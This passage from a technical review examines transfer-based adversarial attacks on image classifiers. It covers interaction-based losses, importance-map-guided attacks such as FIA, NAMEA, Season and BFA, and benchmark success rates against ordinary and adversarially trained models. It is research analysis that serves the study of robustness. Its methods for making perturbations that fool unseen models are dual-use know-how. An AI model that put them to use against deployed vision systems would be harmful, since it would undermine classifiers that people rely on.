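The first sum is additive and uses only the gradient g. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which feature i's gradient changes as feature j increases. Each pair of features appears twice in the double sum, so its interaction is about δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ. JSMA scores pixel pairs using sums of first derivatives, so it omits this term.

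The approximation is exact for the product. It fails for the maximum because that function consists of two linear pieces that meet where x₁ = x₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero wherever it exists, yet the interaction is −1. The logits of a ReLU network are also piecewise linear, so their interactions come from crossing borders between pieces, which the Hessian at a single point cannot capture.

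Exact computation is infeasible for an image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 11.3 billion pairs of values, and each pair has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁶ possible sets S.

### The perturbation as a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to the parts of a perturbation instead of the features of an image. Each player is the change to one pixel, called a perturbation unit. For a set S of units, v(S) is the surrogate's highest wrong-class logit minus its correct-class logit when the attacker applies only the changes in S. The surrogate misclassifies the image when this margin is positive.

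A positive interaction between two units means that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The signs in the table above reverse when an attacker removes features, so the interaction between the two removals is +1 for the maximum and −1 for the product.

A shortcut makes the average interaction computable. Fix a unit i and add up its interactions with all the others. Each one is the difference between another unit's Shapley value with i always present and with i always absent. By completeness, the Shapley values sum to v(all) − v(i alone) in the first case and to v(all but i) − v(none) in the second. The average over all pairs is therefore

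average I = 1/(n − 1) · average over i of [ v(all) − v(all but i) − v(i alone) + v(none) ]

This takes 2n + 2 runs of the network, which is still about 301,000 if each pixel value is a separate unit. So Wang and colleagues divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and treat each cell as one unit, which takes 514 runs.

### Measured interactions and transfer

Wang and colleagues tested whether perturbations with larger interactions transfer less well. They generated perturbations for ImageNet images on two ResNets and two DenseNets, then tested them on the networks of the other family. They varied the penalty on perturbation size across attacks. Because longer perturbations have larger interactions, they stopped every attack at the same L2 length. In every pairing, settings with larger average interactions on the surrogate raised the victim model's margin less.

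Each data point is an average over all the test images for one setting of one kind of attack. The correlation therefore doesn't show that interaction predicts which images will transfer. It also can't show that interaction causes poor transfer, since a setting that fits the perturbation more closely to the surrogate could both increase interaction and reduce transfer.

Comparing different attacks is more informative. VR averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. SGM gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, which bypass some of its layers. The table lists the average interaction of each attack's perturbations.

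| Surrogate | Plain iteration | VR | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | 0.097 | −0.012 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.270 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.395 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.137 | 0.308 |

Both VR and SGM transfer much better than plain iteration. Of the two, the method with the smaller interaction has the higher mean success rate on three surrogates. On ResNet-152 their rates are almost equal, 72.5% for VR and 72.3% for SGM, although VR's interaction is seven times as large as SGM's.

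The interaction measure does not help in choosing a surrogate model. Perturbations made by plain iteration on ResNet-34 have less than half the interaction of those made on DenseNet-121, but their mean success rate on the same seven victim models is lower (43.7% compared with 52.8%).

### The interaction loss

If interactions harm transfer, an attack should do better by penalising them. Wang and colleagues therefore maximise

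loss(x + δ) − λ · average I

The experiments use λ = 1 for ResNet surrogates and λ = 2 for the others. The attacks take 100 steps under an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table gives mean success rates in percent, calculated from the published results, on up to seven undefended victim models, excluding the surrogate. The last column combines the interaction loss with momentum, VR and SGM.

| Surrogate | Plain iteration | Interaction loss | VR | SGM | SGM with interaction loss | All combined |
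|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 43.7 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 39.3 | 61.4 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.8 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 51.3 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 91.2 |

The interaction loss adds 18 to 25 points to plain iteration and 4 to 8 points to SGM. Yet VR, which only averages over noise, beats it on every surrogate. If low interaction fully explained good transfer, the attack that targets it directly should do at least as well as VR, unless VR reduces interactions more. The last column does not isolate the effect of the interaction loss, because Wang and colleagues did not test the other three methods together without it.

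In a few cases the loss reduced success. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 at once, adding the loss raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 60.5% to 78.0%. But it lowered the rate from 99.9% to 94.1% on ResNet-152, one of the attacked models, and from 96.8% to 94.0% on DenseNet-201, which is closely related to DenseNet-121. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding the loss to SGM lowered the success rate on DenseNet-201 from 98.5% to 94.3%. The loss seems to reduce success somewhat on the surrogate and closely related models while increasing it on others.

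For each image, Wang and colleagues scored every attack at the step that worked best against the victim on the other images. This favored all the attacks, since a real transfer attacker could not know that step. They did this because momentum attacks often transfer best partway through and would otherwise have looked worse.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), the same researchers with one additional author, later repeated the experiments three times on 1,000 images. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* reports that the success rate of attacks transferred from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 36.5% to 63.7%, with a spread of less than one percentage point. The gain remained when they dropped best-step scoring for defended victim models, with success rising from 9.8% to 26.5% for attacks from ResNet-34 on the adversarially trained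 Inc-v3ens3. The gain is therefore repeatable, but this was not an independent replication.

### What the loss does in practice

The loss that Wang and colleagues ran is not quite the average interaction. At each step, they drew 32 random batches of 32 grid cells and computed, for each batch B,

v(all) − v(all but B) − v(B alone) + v(none)

This measures the interaction between the batch and the rest of the perturbation. If units interact only in pairs, its expected value is proportional to the average interaction, so the change only rescales λ. If larger sets of units interact, the two quantities may not be proportional.

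The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for the gains. To reduce the interaction, the attack has to raise v(all but B) and v(B alone), so the perturbation must still work when an eighth of it is missing and when only an eighth of it is present. With λ = 1 and the margin as the classification loss, v(all) would cancel out and the attack would optimise only these partial perturbations. It would then be another way of averaging gradients over altered copies of the image, a technique that has improved transfer in both pixel-level and feature-level attacks.

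Each step needs about 64 more gradient computations than plain iteration, two for each batch. Wang and colleagues did not compare the loss with an attack that simply averages its gradients over the same partial perturbations, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from penalising interactions and how much from averaging.

Perturbations optimized with the interaction loss alone, without the classification loss, still transferred moderately well, and better than random noise. This is not very surprising, because the interaction loss depends on the correct label through v and already rewards partial perturbations that raise the margin.

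### What the proofs cover

The 2020 paper's abstract claims a proof that interaction and transferability are negatively correlated. But the paper's propositions compare the interactions of different attacks on the surrogate, and none involves a victim model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier paper had not proved the correlation.

The main proposition is that many small steps produce larger average interactions than one big step. The proof treats the loss as quadratic, leaves out clipping and the sign function, and assumes the Hessian's entries are very small. Wang and colleagues checked this last assumption on CIFAR-10 networks, after replacing ReLU with a smooth function to make the Hessian well defined.

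Taking many small steps instead of one large step can increase the total interaction in a perturbation. Suppose a loss has curvature 2 along one direction and 0 along another, and its gradient starts at 1 in both. A single step of size 1 moves the image by 1 in each direction. Many tiny steps of the same total size also move it by 1 along the flat direction, but they move it by (e² − 1)/2, or about 3.19, along the curved one, because the gradient there grows as the image moves. Zhang and colleagues derive this formula and show that the total interaction in a quadratic loss is δᵀHδ, counting each unit's interaction with itself. When both perturbations are rescaled to length 1, this total is 1.82 for the many steps and 1 for the single step.

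In the same approximation, a modified version of momentum adds only half as much interaction as plain iteration. The theory therefore predicts the least interaction for a single step, more for momentum and the most for plain iteration. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, momentum transferred much better than a single step, although the single step should transfer best if interaction alone decided transfer. The proofs compare attacks of equal strength, and a single step is a weaker attack on the surrogate.

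Zhang and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that a single-step perturbation has smaller interactions when the surrogate spreads its remaining probability more evenly over the wrong classes. They then argue that this even spread should help the attack transfer. If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, the attack will push the image towards "dog", which helps little if the victim ranks "horse" second. If the surrogate has no clear second-ranked class, the attack weakens "cat" instead, which should work on both models.

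This last step assumes that different networks recognise a class by similar features and that they usually differ in which classes they rank second and third. Both assumptions are plausible, but the argument linking balanced predictions to transfer is informal. Zhang and colleagues also restrict it to classes that resemble the correct one, since a surrogate that gave every wrong class the same probability would probably have learned features that transfer badly.

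### Twelve methods, one mechanism?

Zhang and colleagues argue that twelve methods of improving transfer all reduce interactions. The strength of the argument varies:

- For momentum, ILA and a method that seeks flat regions of the loss, they prove that interactions are no larger than with plain iteration.
- For LinBP and a method that spreads excess changes to neighbouring pixels, the proofs cover only classification into two classes.
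- For VR, the proof covers a single step.
- For SGM and two other methods, they argue from similarity, for example by treating SGM as a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

The argument about FIA is the most relevant to importance maps. At FIA's masking rate of 30%, a combination of two pixel values survives in 49% of the masked copies, a combination of ten in 2.8%, and a combination of twenty in less than 0.1%. The averaged weights therefore mostly reflect the effects of single pixels and small combinations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger combinations account for most of the interaction and transfer less well, so a perturbation guided by these weights should have smaller interactions. This is a more specific reason for the aggregate gradient's success than the observation that averaging removes noise.

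All the proofs assume that the perturbation switches few ReLUs on or off. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a fast-gradient image lies in a different linear region from the original, although crossing a few borders between regions need not change much. If no ReLU switched, the logits would be linear in the pixels, and all the curvature in the loss would come from the softmax. But the average interactions in the 2020 paper were differences between logits, taken before the softmax. The proofs and those measurements therefore concern different quantities, so their agreement supports the theory less than it appears to.

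### Why both claims can be true

Additive scores can misdescribe a model even if the parts of the perturbations that transfer best act almost independently. The scores' accuracy depends on how the model responds to every combination of features. An attacker picks only one combination, and its features can act independently even if many others in the model interact.

Suppose the surrogate computes max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄, all the features equal 1, and the attacker can set two of them to zero. Zeroing both x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 1, but zeroing only one of them has no effect. Zeroing x₃ and x₄ also lowers the output by 1, with each contributing 0.5. If the victim has another redundant feature, x₅, also equal to 1, and computes max(x₁, x₂, x₅) + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄, zeroing x₁ and x₂ doesn't change its output, while zeroing x₃ and x₄ still lowers it by 1.

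Each of the four features has a Shapley value of 0.5 on the surrogate. An additive map therefore gives the attacker no reason to prefer the second pair, even though its scores describe that pair perfectly. To find the independent features, the attacker needs information about feature combinations that an additive map does not contain.

The advantage can be written as a formula if one assumes that each of two changes works on the victim with probability p, independently of the other. If together they raise the surrogate's margin by 1 and their interaction is I, the expected rise on the victim is

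p − p(1 − p) · I

With p = 1/2, the formula gives 0.25 for an interaction of +1, 0.5 for no interaction and 0.75 for −1. Redundant changes, the −1 case, do best because the attack still works if either one fails. The interaction loss also rewards negative interactions, so its aim goes beyond "independent" changes. The formula illustrates the idea but does not predict success rates, because real networks do not keep or lose each change independently at random.

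The theory can also fit the finding from sparse attacks that the effects of adding one pixel and removing another are nearly additive, because small interactions add up over many pairs. A grid of 256 cells has 32,640 pairs, so an average interaction of 0.001 per pair, too small to notice in a test of two cells, would change the total by more than 32.

### Archipelago: scores for interacting groups

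Tsang and colleagues designed Archipelago to explain a prediction in terms of a few groups of features. It measures the strength of an interaction separately from the contribution of a group, two quantities that earlier methods had combined. In a film review, for example, "bad" and "awful" each lower the predicted sentiment, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive even though the pair's contribution is negative.

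The method first looks for pairs that interact. It computes the four-corner difference for each pair, divides it by the distances that the two features move from the baseline, and squares the result. It does this once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at the baseline, then averages the two. Pairs that share a feature merge into larger groups, so that the final groups do not overlap. The score of a group G is

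φ(G) = F(only G at its actual values) − F(baseline)

If the method has found all the interactions, the group scores sum to the total change in output, so completeness holds for groups.

For the two-feature mean, Archipelago gives each feature a separate score of 1/2. For the product and the maximum, it puts both features into one group with a score of 1. It distinguishes functions with an interaction from those without, but squaring removes the interaction's sign. An attacker would learn that the two features interact, but not whether changing one is enough.

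The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. A sentence of 20 words needs about 420 runs, an image of 256 regions about 66,000, and an image of 150,528 values more than 22 billion. Merging may join most of an image into a single group if nearly every pair interacts a little, so the user has to decide which interactions are strong enough to count.

Checking only two backgrounds reduces computation. Tsang and colleagues justify it by assuming that actual and baseline values do not form special interactions with each other, which makes sense if the baseline is an empty word. The assumption suits an attack less well, because partway through an attack some features have changed and others have not, and the method does not check such mixtures.

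The Archipelago paper tests its interaction detector on functions with known interactions among 40 features, and compares the method's explanations with human annotations of text and images. It reports that these explanations were considerably easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. Its applications, which include chest X-rays and advertising recommendations, all use the method for explanation. The method could also suggest regions for an attack to change together, but agreement with human annotations would not show that changing those regions works better than changing others.

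### Sum-of-Parts: a model built from groups

Instead of explaining an existing prediction, one can build a model whose output is a sum over groups. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, start with a trained network h and keep its weights fixed. A new attention module selects groups of image patches, each containing the top-scoring 20% of the patches. The network makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second module gives each prediction a weight. The output is

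f(x) = c₁ · h(g₁ ⊙ x) + … + cₘ · h(gₘ ⊙ x)

where gᵢ is the mask for group i and cᵢ is its weight. The second module sets many weights to exactly zero, so a person has only a few groups to inspect.

The design follows from a proof that groups can remove the error of additive scores. If a function of binary features is a sum of m products, m groups are enough to describe every insertion and deletion exactly. For example, a product of 20 features needs one group, and the maximum of two features needs three because max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

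However, the number of products can be huge. Written this way, the maximum of 20 features has 1,048,575 terms, and no smaller set of groups would describe every insertion exactly. You et al. use at most 20 groups. The proof shows that suitable groups exist, but not that training will find them or that 20 will be enough.

The two added modules must be trained, and each prediction then takes up to 20 runs of the original network instead of one. You et al. tested the model on ImageNet photographs, maps of the distribution of matter in the universe, and questions about texts, and reported the lowest errors among models of this type. The original image network's error rate rose from 9.7% to 32.7% when it saw only the 20% of patches that LIME scored highest, so a single group chosen by an additive map loses much of the information.

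They use the groups to check whether a classifier relies on objects or on the background, and to study cosmological data. The sum assigns a contribution to each group but does not show an attacker how the patches inside a group combine. It is exact for the original image but does not predict the output after an attack, because the groups and their weights depend on the image. Changing one patch can alter the weights of groups that do not contain it.

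### Softmax-linked scores for transformers

Leemann and colleagues proved in 2025 that transformers cannot represent the additive models that many explanation methods fit to them. The obstacle is that each attention step takes a weighted average of its tokens. If every token has the value 2, the average is 2 whether there is one token or ten, but an additive model would give 20 for ten.

They propose a softmax-linked model that gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

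f = Σᵢ vᵢ · exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A token's value is the output it would produce alone, and its importance s determines its weight in the average when other tokens are present. For two tokens with values 4 and 0 and equal importance, the output is 2. Raising the second token's importance until its exp(s) is three times that of the first lowers the output to 1, although the second token's value is still 0. A single additive score for each token cannot separate value from importance.

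The explanation needs only two numbers per token instead of one, but fitting them still requires the transformer's outputs for many different inputs. The distinction between the two numbers could matter in an attack on image patches, because lowering a patch's value is a different goal from lowering its share of the average. GeoThreat multiplies attention by its gradient to choose tokens, but it does not fit this model. The formula only approximates a deep transformer, whose later layers mix tokens that have already exchanged information.

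### Querying the model directly

The remaining alternative is to make the proposed change and run the model. This gives the change's exact effect on that model, including every interaction, and requires no assumed baseline or rule for dividing credit. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, although checking every combination of features is infeasible.

An attacker usually does not need Shapley values or average interactions, which cover every possible set of other features, because the attack will never encounter most of those sets. One run of the model is enough to decide whether to add a region to the current perturbation, since only the current state of the image matters. Four runs give the exact interaction of two regions in that state. On a grid of 256 cells, testing each cell as the next addition takes at most 256 runs, and testing every pair takes 32,640.

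Direct querying has the clearest record in attacks of the alternatives to additive scores. Sparse-RS and Gradient-guided Random Search rely on it, and the interaction loss queries the surrogate with partial perturbations at every step. Query results can still mislead a transfer attack because they are exact only for the surrogate. Testing candidate changes on several surrogates would reveal those that work on only one, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of surrogates.

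## Tests of whether perturbing important features works better

The argument for letting an importance map guide an attack has three premises:

- The map marks the features that the surrogate uses.
- Victim models use the same features.
- Changing those features alters decisions more than an equal change elsewhere would.

A high success rate alone confirms none of these. Most map-guided attacks also average gradients over altered copies of the image, which tends to improve transfer with or without a map.

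### Does the map mark what the surrogate uses?

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that a change too small to see can rearrange an importance map while the label stays the same. They tested saliency maps, integrated gradients and a related attribution method on image classifiers. Even after random changes of 8/255 per pixel, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000.

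For example, if the output is max(x₁, x₂) and the features are 0.50 and 0.49, the gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Raising the second feature by 0.02 swaps the two gradients, although the output rises by only 0.01. Each map is correct for its own input, so a fragile map is not necessarily wrong. But fragility worsens the problem of keeping importance weights fixed during an attack.

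A map could also be stable but depend little on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. It also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes under these tests cannot depend much on what the network has learned. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, changed very little.

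However, passing this test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that uninformative noise maps pass it easily. They also showed that channels with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output after the layers above them are randomized, so an accurate map may stay partly the same.

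In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images and trained a new network on what was left. If a map finds the informative pixels, the new network should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels missing. Plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than a random choice by this measure. Averaging the squared gradients over noisy copies of each image, or taking the variance of the gradients over those copies, did beat a random choice.

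The result partly reflects the data. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a new network still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% on full images. The original network may have relied on the removed pixels while the new one learned to classify images without them. But a victim model is also trained separately, so it too may rely on different pixels from the original network.

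### Do victim models use the same features?

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how removing a surrogate's important region affects other models. They used Grad-CAM to locate this region for a ResNet-18 in 1,000 ImageNet images, filled it with random noise, and measured other networks' accuracy on the altered images. As the masked area grew, accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by no more than 10% for transformers.

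This suggests that convolutional networks share more important regions with each other than with transformers. But transformers might also be less affected by missing regions in general. Masking an equal area at random, or the region that matters most to a transformer, would help distinguish the two explanations. The maps of all the networks also overlapped strongly after the region was removed, so the models seem to rely on similar evidence when the most obvious part of the object is missing.

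In *Season*, Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) split input gradients into coarse patterns and fine detail, and found that the ratio of fine to coarse energy was 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for a ViT. Perturbing an object's texture could therefore disturb the ResNet-50 much more than the ViT, even if both models' importance maps highlight the object.

Training matters as well as architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one made robust by adversarial training. They used PGD, the plain iterative attack with a random start, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the attack's success rates in percent on 500 images that all the tested models classified correctly.

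| Surrogate | Ordinary ResNet-50 as victim | Robust ResNet-50 as victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.6 | 32.2 |

Almost no attacks transfer from the ordinary network to the robust one, although the two have the same layers. The robust network's resistance can't fully explain this, because an attack made directly on that network succeeds on nearly a third of the images.

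At 16/255, attacks made on a robust surrogate can transfer far better than attacks made on an ordinary one. PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, on 68.0% of the images and an ordinary ViT on 71.4%. PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled them on 8.8% and 3.0%. This may be because a robust network does not rely on fine, model-specific patterns, so an attack has to alter broader features that other models also use. However, the two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Wang and colleagues also suspect that large perturbations simply damage the image. The two explanations overlap, since damaging features that every model relies on would also produce good transfer.

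### What matching maps can show

The same paper illustrates this shared sensitivity with adversarial sensitivity maps, which give each pixel value a 1 if the gradient is clearly positive, a −1 if it is clearly negative, and a 0 if it is close to zero. Maps from ordinary classifiers look noisy and agree weakly with one another, while maps from robust classifiers concentrate on the objects and look more alike.

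These images could seem to explain why perturbations transfer between robust models. But a small fast-gradient step on the surrogate changes the victim's loss by about

ε · Σᵢ sign(sᵢ) · vᵢ

where s and v are the two models' gradients. Agreement between signed gradient maps is thus already close to a prediction of transfer. Finding that the two go together confirms the linear approximation, but does not reveal why the gradients agree.

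Ordinary saliency maps are even weaker evidence because they drop the signs. Suppose the gradient of the surrogate's loss is (2, 1) and the gradient of the victim's is (−2, −1). The saliency maps are identical, but adding 0.1 to both inputs raises the surrogate's loss by 0.3 and lowers the victim's by 0.3. Similar maps can therefore illustrate a shared feature without showing that attacking it will work. One could test for a cause by perturbing only the places where two models' maps agree and comparing the result with an equal perturbation where they disagree.

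Robust models seem to share some weaknesses. At 4/255, PGD transferred between different robust classifiers 5.8% of the time on average. The rate was 5.9% for OPS, a more elaborate attack that averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations. Between ordinary classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rates were 2.8% for PGD and 14.3% for OPS. Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer between robust models comes from the models rather than from attack design. Transfer rates between robust models are low partly because these models are hard to attack at all. Even against the robust model they were optimised on, PGD succeeded on only 30.2% of images on average and OPS on 10.9%.

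### Is the budget better spent on important features?

Whether perturbing important features works better matters most for sparse attacks and patches, where the attacker has to choose a location. Results so far are mixed. FIA's weighted loss and GeoThreat's choice of tokens outperformed versions without importance scores, but ranking new pixels by gradient helped sparse attacks little and sometimes made them worse.

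An attack can also succeed without changing the pixels that support the original label. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg confined visible noise to about 2% of an image's pixels and kept it off the main object. The noise still fooled an Inception-v3 network with high success rates by adding strong evidence for another class. A map of what supported the original decision would have given low scores to the background where the noise was placed. The attacker had access to the model and could change the chosen pixels freely, so the result does not directly apply to transfer attacks with small perturbations.

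### An attack that includes non-attention areas

NAMEA, an ensemble attack by Zou and colleagues, is a more relevant test. It uses two convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates. These rely on different regions, so the rationale is that areas that have little effect on one surrogate may matter to another kind of model.

At each of ten steps, NAMEA computes two gradients. For the first, it takes 16 small trial steps, each on one of the surrogates, and keeps the last gradient. For the second, it takes 16 more, but before each one it hides the chosen surrogate's most important Grad-CAM region behind random noise. It then adds the second gradient to the first only outside the hidden region and changes every pixel by the sign of the sum.

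The table gives mean success rates in percent with a budget of 8/255. SMER is an earlier ensemble attack that learns how much weight to give each surrogate.

| Basic attack | Victims | SMER | NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 9 transformers | 32.6 | 46.7 |
| Plain iteration | 8 convolutional networks | 38.7 | 51.0 |
| Momentum | 9 transformers | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| Momentum | 8 convolutional networks | 54.3 | 63.2 |
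| Momentum and random resizing | 9 transformers | 72.1 | 77.5 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 8 convolutional networks | 78.5 | 83.7 |

Leaving out the gradient computed with the region hidden lowered the mean success rate by 9.2 points, and leaving out the other gradient lowered it by 7.4. Zou and colleagues call the use of this other gradient "attention" training, but it is the ordinary gradient of the whole image. Their ablation therefore compares an attack that uses only the full image with one that also uses the image with the surrogate's main evidence hidden, rather than comparing important regions with unimportant ones.

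The second part of the attack seems to do more than supply extra gradients. When Zou and colleagues replaced the hidden regions with randomly shuffled and rotated blocks, using the same number of copies, the attack did worse. It also did worse when the second part was given only the important region or a random patch. These last two versions removed the rest of the image instead of filling it with noise, which may account for part of the difference. In the full attack, filling the hidden regions with noise worked about 2.7 points better than filling them with black or white when the basic attack was plain iteration.

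NAMEA still perturbs the important region by the full step, in the direction set by the ordinary gradient. The attack works best when it hides only the highest-scoring part of the map, and gets weaker as it hides more. Some of the object probably remains visible in the "non-attention" area. These results support looking for evidence that the surrogate currently makes little use of, as in the earlier example of redundant features, but they do not show that the background is a better place for the perturbation budget.

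Random transformations also provide part of the same benefit. NAMEA's lead over SMER on transformers falls from 14.1 points with plain iteration to 5.4 when both attacks use momentum and random resizing.

### Season and background texture

Season splits the gradient into coarse and fine parts, aims to concentrate the fine part on the background, and removes whatever the fine perturbation shares with the coarse one. Wang and colleagues argue that background texture will mislead convolutional networks without interfering with the attack on the broad shapes that transformers use.

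They added Season to eight existing attacks, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 5,000 images. The mean success rate on eight victim models rose by 6.6 points. Two of the attacks, one that smooths gradients and one that uses darkened copies of the image, gained 15.5 and 16.0 points, while the other six gained 3.6 on average. In a further test with five surrogates, two budgets and two of the attacks, the effect ranged from −0.6 to +3.6 points and averaged 1.1. The larger gains therefore depend heavily on which attack Season modifies.

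Only part of this has to do with low saliency. The table gives success rates for 1,024 images, with and without the mask that favours low-saliency pixels. The mean covers a ResNet-101, a ViT and Mixer-B, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Version | Mean without mask | Mean with mask | ViT without mask | ViT with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 53.0 | 53.8 | 29.9 | 31.0 |
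| With the gradient split | 54.8 | 56.4 | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| Split, with overlap removed | 56.4 | 56.8 | 36.1 | 35.1 |

The mask raises mean attack success by 0.4 to 1.6 points. In the complete method, however, it lowers success on the ViT, the kind of victim model that Season is mainly meant to attack.

Another problem is that, according to the published equations, Season's mask should have almost no effect on the attack. The mask keeps the fine gradient unchanged at the 15% of pixels with the lowest saliency and multiplies it by 0.7 everywhere else. The attack then accumulates these gradients and takes the sign, which a fixed positive weight cannot change. If a pixel's accumulated gradient is −2, multiplying it by 0.7 gives −1.4, and the pixel moves exactly as before. The measured gains may therefore come from a detail of the code that the equations leave out. Season is weak evidence for perturbing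 the background until someone tests the placement separately.

### How the attacks rank under common settings

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also tests map-guided attacks, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in percent. The mean is taken over eight ordinary models, including the surrogate, and five defences.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean |
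|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, no map | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 40.5 |
| DANAA | 86.3 | 69.9 | 23.4 | 56.6 |
| RPA | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 71.6 |
| OPS, no map | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

FIA and NAA barely beat momentum in this benchmark, although both had large reported leads in their original tests. Which of the two ranks higher is uncertain, because FIA's thirteen individual rates average 41.0%, not the published 38.6%. The ResNets recommended for the benchmark are newer pretrained versions, trained on more varied images. A change of surrogate weights might explain part of the drop, as might the choice of layer.

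Better weights can still make a large difference, as RPA and BFA show. BFA (Blackbox Feature-driven Attack), the most successful map-guided attack in the benchmark, computes its weights on intermediate images from an iterative attack. It is designed to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models use, rather than simply target whatever matters most to the surrogate. It also treats positive and negative weights differently.

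OPS has a much higher mean than any attack that uses a map. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing different families of attack directly, since an attacker can combine them. That is sensible for judging improvements within a family, but testing whether a map is worth using requires a comparison with attacks that have no map, ideally with the same amount of computation. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues ask future researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

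The benchmark reports many signs of unfair comparison in the original papers. An attack that corrects each gradient using nearby images averages 52.7%, yet two later gradient-based methods reach only 36.3% and 39.9%. Some papers compared new transformation attacks with gradient-based attacks instead of earlier transformation attacks. Others tested images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store, so the benchmark recommends saving every image before testing it.

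Feature-level attacks also have less of an advantage in targeted tests. BFA's average success rate is only 4.3%, and even on the surrogate it reaches the target class on 24.8% of images. FFT, which combines importance weights for two classes, averages 13.3%, slightly below the 14.8% of an attack that directly raises the target class's logit.

### Smaller budgets and stricter protocols

In their July 2026 study of robust defences, Wang and colleagues question whether success at 16/255 reveals much about shared weaknesses. They prefer a budget of 4/255, targeted attacks, and images that all the models classify correctly beforehand. They tested BFA and P2FA, but not FIA or NAA. P2FA perturbs hidden features according to their importance, then searches for pixels that produce the change. The table gives mean success rates in percent for attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B,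 ViT-B and Swin-B.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Target class, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no map | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| P2FA | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| OPS, no map | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

Even a genuine shared weakness would be harder to exploit with a quarter of the budget, so the fall from 51.4% to 6.9% does not prove that BFA's earlier success came from general damage to the image. Comparing BFA with PGD at the smaller budget is more useful. On ConvNeXt-B, BFA succeeds on 13.2% of images and PGD on 3.4%. On ViT-B, the rates are 2.0% and 1.4%, a difference of only three images out of 500. At this budget, importance weights seem to help mainly within the same broad type of architecture.

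The choice of surrogate can matter more than the importance map. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, plain PGD using the robust Swin-B reached 71.4% against ViT-B, while BFA using the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 30.6%. Against ConvNeXt-B, BFA was slightly ahead, with 71.4% to PGD's 68.0%.

A theoretical comparison makes a similar point. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, derive an upper limit on an attack's expected loss over possible victim models, where a low loss means a successful attack:

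victim loss ≤ surrogate loss + sharpness penalty + η · model difference + constant

The sharpness penalty is small if the attack still works after slight changes to the image. The model difference, weighted by η, measures how much the surrogates differ from the victims. Zheng and colleagues place both FIA and NAA among attacks that improve only the surrogate loss. Their attack, DRAP, also seeks flat regions and uses a varied set of surrogates, with ordinary and robust versions of both convolutional networks and transformer-like models. They report significant improvements over 23 earlier attacks.

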